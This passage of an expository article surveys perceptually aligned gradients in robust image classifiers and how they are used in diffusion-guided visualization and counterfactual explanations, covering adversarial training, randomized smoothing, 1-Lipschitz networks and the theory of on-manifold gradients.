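# Perceptually aligned gradients of robust classifiers in diffusion-guided visualization

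## How does a diffusion model draw what a classifier responds to?

Diffusion-guided visualization is a technique for finding out what an image classifier responds to. An image classifier is a neural network that scores an image for each class in a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "volcano". A diffusion model is a separate network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. If each step also nudges the image toward a higher classifier score for one class, the finished image should show what raises that score.

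How readable the image is depends on the classifier. Changes too small for a person to see can alter most classifiers' answers, and steering with such a classifier tends to add changes of this kind. Classifiers trained to resist these changes have gradients that show features a person would associate with the class. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) introduced them to diffusion models.

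### Gradient ascent on pixels

The simplest way to study a classifier is to find the images in a dataset that score highest. But if the top images for "dog" all show dogs on grass, it is unclear whether the dog or the grass caused the high scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues for constructing an image instead, because this helps to separate what causes a score from what merely accompanies it. The target can be the score of a class or the activation of a single unit inside the network.

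Construction needs a gradient. Training a network uses the gradient of its error with respect to its weights. Visualization holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the pixels. This input gradient is the direction in pixel space in which a small change to the image raises the output fastest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update, for an output $f(x)$ and a step size $\eta$:

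$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Repeating this from random noise does raise the output, but the result is mostly grain, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person but to which the network responds strongly. Part of the cause is the network's architecture. *Feature Visualization* reports that layers that shrink the image imprint a checkerboard pattern on the gradient. The more general problem is that the update does nothing to keep the image looking like a photograph. Natural images form a thin set, the data manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays, and the ascent can leave it.

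Researchers have tried many constraints to keep the image natural, from penalizing high frequencies to randomly shifting the image between steps. The strongest is a learned prior, a generative model that has learned from data what images look like. Learned priors give the most photorealistic visualizations, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it can be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the prior. Diffusion models are learned priors, so the images they produce have the same problem.

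A strong prior also affects which output it makes sense to maximize. A classifier computes a raw score for each class (a logit), then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Without a prior, the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to suppress the other classes, and *Feature Visualization* found that maximizing logits gave better pictures. A good generative model makes probabilities usable, and the diffusion methods below all use the logarithm of a probability when they target a class.

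### Adversarial examples and robust classifiers

The grain is closely related to another phenomenon. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give some other chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

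The second condition only keeps the $m$ pixel values in their legal range. The researchers found such changes, all very hard to see, for every network and image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", at an average distortion of about 0.0065 on that zero-to-one scale. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the effect isn't specific to one training run.

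Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that requires only a weighted sum. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$, with one weight per pixel value, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative weight. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changing each by 0.007, which is too little to notice, moves the score by roughly $1000m$. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

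Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, with the sign of the input gradient in place of the sign of the weights. They also mixed attacked images into training, an early form of adversarial training. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who posed it as a problem with two nested parts:

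$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $L$ for its error on an image $x$ with true label $y$, and $S$ for the set of changes an attacker may make, typically all those that move no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent:

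$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y))\big)$$

Each step moves the pixels by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the allowed set if it has left. After a few steps, training updates the weights on the attacked image with its original label. The attack uses the same kind of pixel ascent as visualization, but it raises the classifier's error and keeps the image close to the original.

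A classifier trained this way is called robust because small worst-case changes to an image usually don't change its answer. An ordinary classifier lacks this protection. Robustness varies in degree and holds only for the kind and size of change covered in training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All four were trained with three attack steps per image and a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value. The best, a Swin-L network, correctly classifies 79.7% of clean test images and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks with the same limit.

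Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. People who deploy a classifier for its accuracy will therefore mostly deploy an ordinary one, so the classifier that visualization needs to explain will usually be an ordinary one.

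### From noise to image, with a classifier steering

To train a diffusion model, one takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (from here on $\epsilon$ means noise, no longer the attacker's limit):

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one, where the image is almost clean, to nearly zero, where it is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ takes the noisy image and is trained to predict the noise. Sampling runs in reverse, starting from pure noise $x_T$. At each step, the network's prediction gives the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that is either fixed or learned, and the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from that distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used 250 steps for most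 of the ImageNet pictures in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*.

The noise prediction doubles as an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of images at that noise level:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Moving against the predicted noise moves the image towards regions where images are common. Gradients of log-densities add, and this makes steering simple. Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images that belong to class $y$ as $p(x_t\mid y) = p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)/p(y)$. Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the image and drops out:

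$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the second term is the input gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Classifier guidance adds this gradient at every sampling step.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already used this recipe on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, carried it to ImageNet the following year. Their derivation, which builds on earlier work, multiplies the Gaussian for the next step by the classifier's probability and treats the log-probability as a straight line near the mean. The product is again a Gaussian, with the same covariance and a shifted mean:

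$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Under Bayes' rule, the scale $s$ should be 1. In practice that was too weak with an unconditional diffusion model, which is trained without class labels. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% for the finished images, but the images didn't look like that class. At larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did. Using a scale $s$ amounts to sampling from a density proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$, so larger scales favour images the classifier is most confident about. They also reduce variety. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 cut recall, a measure of how much of the diversity of real images the samples cover, from 0.65 to 0.44.

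The guidance equation also works backwards. Moving one term across gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

so a diffusion model that can produce both a conditional and an unconditional score already contains a classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, call this the implicit classifier, $p(y\mid x_t)\propto p(x_t\mid y)/p(x_t)$, and amplify the difference between the two scores to steer generation with no separate classifier at all. The identity is exact only for exact scores. The outputs of a neural network need not be the gradient of anything, and Ho and Salimans warn that the difference between two learned scores is in general no classifier's gradient.

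For visualization, the implicit classifier is mainly a problem, because it adds class features that don't come from the classifier under study. A diffusion model conditioned on "volcano" will draw a volcano whether or not the classifier under study has learned what one looks like. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore used an unconditional diffusion model, so that all class-specific features would have to come from the classifiers that guide it.

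### Classifiers that have only seen clean images

Dhariwal and Nichol wanted better pictures and could build a classifier for that purpose. They trained it on images at every noise level because its inputs during sampling are noisy. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier cannot choose how it was trained. It was usually trained on clean photographs, so its gradient on a heavily noised image is of little use.

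The usual way around this is to show the classifier a guess at the clean image. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the network's prediction in place of the true noise, gives the denoised estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler then substitutes $p(y\mid\hat{x}_0)$ for $p(y\mid x_t)$ in the guidance formula, though the two aren't equal. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and a network that minimizes squared error predicts something close to their average, so the classifier receives a blurry image early in sampling.

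Guidance still has to change $x_t$, since that is the image the sampler is working on. The gradient must therefore travel from the classifier's output back to $\hat{x}_0$, and from there back through the diffusion network to $x_t$:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat{x}_0) = \Big(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p(y\mid\hat{x}_0)$$

So the diffusion model shapes the steering signal as well as the picture. The backward pass through the diffusion model also takes a lot of memory. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, spread batches of 50 images over four 80-gigabyte graphics processors and found that this pass used the most memory.

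The same method works for a model's internal units. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) sample from a density proportional to $p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the activation of a feature inside the vision model DINOv3 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Replacing $s(x)$ with $\log p(y\mid x)$ gives classifier guidance with scale $\beta$. They too compute the gradient on the denoised estimate. For 100 randomly chosen features, human raters scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. The guided images averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for a modern form of pixel ascent that reached similar activations. The gap is large, though there were only four raters. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior over natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to. *DEXTER* (2025)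 instead optimizes the text prompt of an image generator until the generated images activate the chosen unit, which limits the search to images a prompt can produce.

### Editing a photograph

Sampling from pure noise shows what the classifier responds to in general. Often, though, the question is what would have to change in one particular photograph for the classifier to call, for example, a cheetah a leopard. A counterfactual image shows this. It is a version of the photograph, changed as little as possible, that the classifier assigns to another chosen class.

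Augustin and colleagues add noise to a photograph up to step 100 of 200, halfway through the diffusion process, and run guided sampling from there. This removes detail but leaves the rough layout. At each sampling step, they add the classifier's gradient and, to preserve the rest of the scene, subtract the gradient of a distance between the denoised estimate and the original photograph.

They set three demands on the result:

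- Validity: the explained classifier assigns the image to the chosen class with high probability.
- Realism: the image looks like a natural photograph.
- Closeness: it differs from the original only as much as the change of class requires.

Väth and colleagues measure the validity of counterfactual images by target accuracy, the share that the explained classifier assigns to the chosen class. They measure realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and closeness by the distance to the original, either in pixels or in the activations of a separate network. As a further check, they compute oracle target accuracy, the share of images assigned to the chosen class by an independent oracle, in their case a committee of other classifiers.

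The extra check is there because an adversarial example can also be valid and close to the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the search for a counterfactual as minimizing a prediction error for the new class plus a distance to the original. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the same two quantities to make images that a classifier mislabeled as ostriches. The two problems differ only in that a counterfactual must also look realistic, and adding faint noise to a good photograph barely makes it less realistic. Starting from a diffusion model isn't enough to prevent this either. When Augustin and colleagues guided theirs with an ordinary classifier alone, the photographs hardly changed.

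## What are perceptually aligned gradients, and which classifiers have them?

The usual test for perceptually aligned gradients is to take a photograph, change it over many steps by following the classifier's gradient for another class, and look at the result. The photograph turns grainy if the classifier is an ordinary one, but begins to look like the other class if the classifier is robust. Adversarial training doesn't directly reward this resemblance, since it only penalizes wrong answers on slightly altered photographs.

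### From side effect to named property

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly wanted to explain why robust classifiers lose accuracy, but they also computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each pixel. They did this for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The gradients of ordinary classifiers looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained classifiers followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

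The researchers then used projected gradient descent to alter test photographs in ways that raised the classifier's error, allowing much larger changes than training had covered. With an ordinary classifier, the result was a noisy version of the original, but with a robust classifier, it could often pass for a picture of another class.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that this happens because robustness is a form of invariance. Tiny changes to pixel values don't affect what people see, so a classifier that has learned to ignore them should rely on features closer to the ones people use. A toy problem in the same paper shows how training can change which features a classifier relies on. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a tiny mean $\eta y$. A single weak feature barely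 predicts the label, but the average of all $d$ has variance $1/d$, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time once $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can change each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average to below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

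The input gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore has a gradient spread evenly over $d$ features that mean little individually, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on the strong one. Similarly, when linear classifiers were trained on handwritten fives and sevens, the ordinary one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, but the robust one did not.

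None of this proves that the features left after robust training are the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory". They also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with earlier observing the same kind of effect in digit and character classifiers trained with a penalty on the input gradient.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of its photographs and drew a random starting image from it. They then followed the robust classifier's gradient toward the class, staying within a fixed distance of the start. They used no generative network and none of the smoothness penalties that gradient ascent on pixels needs with ordinary classifiers. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs,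 turned horses into zebras and made sketches look like photographs. It could also add grass or sky to a chosen region by raising the activation of a single unit inside the network.

The robust classifier's images score better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one quality measure and worse on another. Their Inception Score on ImageNet, which rises when a separate classifier labels the images confidently, was 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over to other networks and could inflate the confidence that the Inception Score rewards. So even when the images are recognizable, part of their Inception Score may come from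 patterns that people don't notice.

The classifier behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so good pictures don't require an accurate classifier. The pictures also don't always show the object. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a classifier may rely on the background when the task is very simple, as some of their robust horse-and-zebra classifiers did. A changed background is a failure when the goal is to edit the image, but it would be the correct result when the goal is to explain the classifier.

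Up to this point, the evidence came mostly from adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another route to robustness, randomized smoothing. It replaces a network $f$ with its average output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

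Averaging makes the output change slowly, and the answer provably stays constant within a certain distance of $x$. In their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues used an underlying network trained on photographs with random noise added, not on adversarially perturbed ones. They estimated the gradient at each step by averaging over 20 noisy copies and allowed a total Euclidean change of 40, which is roughly a tenth of the full range per pixel value for a 224 by 224 image. The smoothed ImageNet network and an adversarially trained one both produced features of the target class, but the ordinary network did not.

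The images often lacked global coherence. A synthesized "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes. A larger noise level $\sigma$ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. With a large $\sigma$, the ascent tended to produce one coherent object, while with a small $\sigma$ it scattered parts of the object across the image. Kaur and colleagues concluded that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. The evidence from two training methods makes this a reasonable guess but does not prove it.

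### Three findings under one name

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Kaur and colleagues with coining the term and point out that researchers have since used it for different things:

- Highlighting: at a given photograph, a robust classifier's gradient is strongest on the parts that matter for the class and weak on distractors.
- Generation: following the gradient for many steps draws features of the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues used the term in this sense.
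- Sharper maps after averaging: SmoothGrad, a technique that averages a classifier's gradients over noisy copies of a photograph, gives a clearer picture than a single gradient.

A gradient that outlines a dog shows where the classifier is sensitive, but it may contain little information about how to make the dog look like a cat. To be useful for generation, a gradient needs the right content as well as the right location, and it has to stay useful as the image moves away from the original. Diffusion guidance needs gradients of this kind because it adds them to the image at every step.

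SmoothGrad is closely related to randomized smoothing. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_x f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary classifier therefore estimates the input gradient of the classifier's smoothed version. The smoothed version is a different function and can make different predictions, so a sharper map isn't necessarily more faithful to the original classifier.

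Most of the evidence for highlighting is visual. For instance, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) plotted the loss gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers and found that the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face (*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*). A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), had already objected that claims of human alignment rested mostly on such pictures and called for formal tests with human subjects.

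A little robustness may be enough to give a classifier perceptually aligned gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with what it calls a quasi-robust classifier, which is trained against only very small changes to its inputs. This classifier has structured gradients and keeps high accuracy. More robustness doesn't always help. Srinivas and colleagues measured the similarity between classifiers' gradients and a diffusion model's score, and found that it peaked at moderate robustness and then declined.

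### Training for alignment directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, does training for aligned gradients produce robustness? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this. The same three researchers had introduced robust classifiers to diffusion guidance the year before. Their training objective adds a second term to the usual classification error $L_{CE}$:

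$$L(x,y) = L_{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\ g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

For each of the $C$ classes, the new term compares the input gradient of that class's score with a target direction $g(x,c)$. The term is zero when the two point the same way, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training uses only the original photographs, so any gain in robustness cannot have come from training on attacked or noisy images.

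Nobody has a correct set of target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried simple substitutes, such as the direction from the current photograph to an arbitrary photograph of class $c$, to the class average, or to the nearest member of the class. They also used the implicit classifier inside a diffusion model, setting $g$ to the conditional score minus the unconditional score. This needs a medium noise level, because with too much noise the direction has little to do with the photograph, and with too little the two scores are nearly identical.

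The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier classified correctly, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The Euclidean attacks limit the total size of the change to 0.5. The per-pixel attacks change each value by at most 8/255, or 4/255 on STL, a small dataset of 96 by 96 images.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
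|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned to one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| | Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| | Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| | Adversarial, per-pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned to one image per class | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
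| | Aligned to diffusion scores | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| | Adversarial, Euclidean | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned to diffusion scores | 74.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| | Adversarial, per-pixel | 54.9 | 46.3 | 28.3 |

Alignment training clearly makes classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it comes close to adversarial training against Euclidean attacks. It does better than adversarial training with a vision transformer or with little training data. The comparison somewhat favours alignment training, because it also uses what a second model, the diffusion model, has learned. Increasing $\lambda$ made the images produced by ascent look more like the target class and helped the classifier resist more attacks.

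It is less clear that perceptual meaning makes these classifiers robust. Training the ResNet-18's gradients to point toward one arbitrary photograph raised its accuracy under Euclidean attack from 0% to 46.6%, even though moving in that direction only blends one picture into another. Part of the benefit may come from replacing grainy gradients with smooth ones. On the vision transformer, however, this crude target gave only 15.5%, compared with 61.0% for the diffusion scores, so better targets do matter there. Ganz and colleagues note that no numerical measure of alignment existed when they wrote, and they judged it by looking at images produced by gradient ascent. Their tests used small images and did not include ImageNet.

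### Networks with a limited slope

Another way to get robustness is to build it into the network by making it 1-Lipschitz. This means that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs: $|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|$. Suppose such a network sorts images into two classes by the sign of the score $f(x)$. An image with score 3 must then lie at least a distance of 3 from the nearest image with the opposite label, so no perturbation smaller than 3 can change its label.

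In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied networks that combine this constraint with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Here, that means moving the images of one class onto those of the other over the shortest total distance. The loss pushes the average scores of the two classes as far apart as the constraint allows, and also penalizes images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

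The loss determines where the gradient points. An optimal transport plan pairs images of one class with images of the other. The scores of a pair can differ by at most the distance between them, and at the optimum they differ by exactly that much. The score must then change at its maximum rate along the straight line between the two images, so the gradient lies along that line. For an image $x$ in the positive class, its partner is

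$$x - t\,\nabla_x f(x) \quad\text{for some } t\ge 0$$

Serrurier and colleagues also prove that, for well-separated classes, the nearest adversarial example is $x - f(x)\nabla_x f(x)$, which lies on the same line. The smallest change that fools such a classifier therefore moves the input part of the way toward an actual member of the other class, whereas the smallest change that fools an ordinary classifier usually looks like grainy noise.

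The proofs concern an exactly optimal two-class classifier, which trained networks only approximate. Following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5 and changed hair colour and mouth shape in photographs of faces. Judging by its gradients, a cat-versus-dog classifier appeared to recognize cats mainly by eye colour and nose size. On ImageNet, the altered images were less clear, perhaps because a transport plan is hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes. ImageNet accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for an unconstrained ResNet-50, and training took three to six times as long.

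This work also provides some of the human tests that the 2020 review asked for. Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks' gradient maps with ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the important parts of ImageNet photographs. The 1-Lipschitz networks matched these maps better than any of more than 100 other networks, including one trained to match them. This is strong evidence for highlighting, but it doesn't test generation, because the maps record where people look, not what they see there. Even good maps may not help users much. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the same researchers, reports that such maps helped users find biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

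### What robust classifiers accept far from photographs

In most of these experiments, the gradient ascent starts from a photograph or from something with a photograph's colours. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from noise and get much less encouraging results. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they set every pixel value to a random number between 0 and 1, follow the gradient of the class's log-probability, and stop as soon as confidence passes 90%.

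They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when all the variation is along one direction, and it equals the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10 images) when the variation is equal in all directions. Real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network accepts as members of a class have a ratio of about 3,060. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network accepts exponentially more images than a person would, which Salvatore and colleagues call exponential misalignment. This would also explain adversarial examples, because a set of accepted images that fills nearly the whole space passes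 close to every photograph.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples still looked like noise. A network that resisted attacks on 43.2% of test images produced no recognizable samples in any class. Another, which resisted attacks on 71.1%, produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes where its participation ratio was below 150.

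Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether the accepted images at least vary in the same ways as real images. They took enough of the main directions of variation among real images to cover 90% of the variance, took the same number among the accepted images, and measured the angles between the two sets. The overlap was about what random directions would give for ordinary networks, and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

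This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because an input gradient is a direction at one image, whereas the participation ratio and the overlap describe a whole set of accepted images, most of them far from any photograph. Adversarial training covers only images close to the training photographs, so a classifier can have sensible gradients there and still accept noise elsewhere. The 90% threshold also makes the test harder for robust networks. They typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so an image must get higher confidence than a typical photograph to count as a sample.

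So whether gradient ascent on a robust classifier produces a recognizable image probably depends on the starting image as well as the classifier. Diffusion guidance offers a fairly good starting point when the classifier receives the denoised estimate. Early in sampling, that estimate is a blurry image, which is closer to the starting images Santurkar and colleagues used than to random pixels.

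## Why does robust training align gradients with what people see?

Robust classifiers have gradients that follow visible features, even though adversarial training treats every direction in pixel space alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training mainly removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead away from the data manifold. The remaining sensitivity lies along the manifold, so the gradient shows changes that turn one natural image into another.

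### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

The data manifold is nearly flat close to a photograph $x$, and the directions that stay on it form its tangent space. Any small change $u$ to the pixels splits into a part within the tangent space and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. The first part might tilt a head or brighten a flower, while the second adds something like grain. If $P_x$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space, then $u_{\text{off}} = u - P_x u$.

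Srinivas and colleagues define two ratios for a single output $f$ of the classifier. A classifier has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho_1$ if, for random noise $u$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1$$

A small $\rho_1$ means that little of the output's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part. The other ratio concerns the input gradient. A classifier has on-manifold gradient alignment $\rho_2$ if

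$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f(x) - P_x\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

At $\rho_2=0$ the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space.

Theorem 1 shows that the two ratios become equal as Gaussian noise shrinks to zero. For small noise, the output changes by the dot product of $\nabla_x f(x)$ and $u$. If the noise on each pixel value has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean square of this product is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$. When $u_{\text{off}}$ replaces $u$, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes. Dividing cancels $\sigma^2$, so the first ratio reduces to the second.

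Suppose a gradient has an on-manifold part of length 3 and an off-manifold part of length 1. Its squared length is $9+1=10$, so the gradient ratio is $1/10=0.1$. Small noise changes the output by a mean square of $10\sigma^2$, and the off-manifold part of the noise alone changes it by $\sigma^2$, so the noise ratio is also 0.1. For larger noise the two ratios can differ, because the manifold curves and a long step away from it can land on another part of it.

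The ratios describe how a classifier's sensitivity is divided between directions on and off the manifold, not its total size. A classifier whose gradient lies entirely on the manifold can still change its answer after a small on-manifold change. The ratios also depend on the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues used a tangent space of 128 directions among 3,072 pixel values. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off that manifold, so a ratio of 0.1 would mean the gradient was very strongly concentrated on it.

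### The ideal classifier ignores distractors

Theorem 1 doesn't explain why a classifier should have either property. For this, Srinivas and colleagues turn to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes exact class probabilities from the true density $p(x\mid y)$ of each class. With equally common classes, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i) - \sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

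Every term on the right is a multiple of one class's score, so if all the scores lie in the tangent space, the sum of the terms does too. The proof assumes that the scores meet this condition. It also requires densities that exist off the manifold. Natural images have no density there, so Srinivas and colleagues assume slightly noised data, like the data a diffusion model learns from.

They then use a mask to divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels such that the rest of the image, the distractor, has the same distribution for every class. If a dataset shows cats and dogs in the same range of places, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

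Because the distractor looks the same for every class, it contributes the same vector $d$ to every class's score. The class probabilities sum to one, so its contribution to the ideal classifier's gradient is

$$d - \sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,d = 0$$

By Theorem 2, the ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal part of the manifold and is zero on the distractor. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they have this property.

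However, the dataset's statistics, not human judgment, determine what counts as signal. If most dogs in a dataset stand on grass, the grass is part of the signal, and even the ideal classifier responds to it. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many varied classes there may be no distractor, since the background nearly always carries some evidence about the class. This is probably true of ImageNet, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect the gradient to pick out the object.

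### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Trained classifiers aren't Bayes-optimal, so the account still has to connect robust training to off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments. One starts from gradient-norm regularization, a form of robust training that adds a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient to the classification error $\ell$. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty splits in two:

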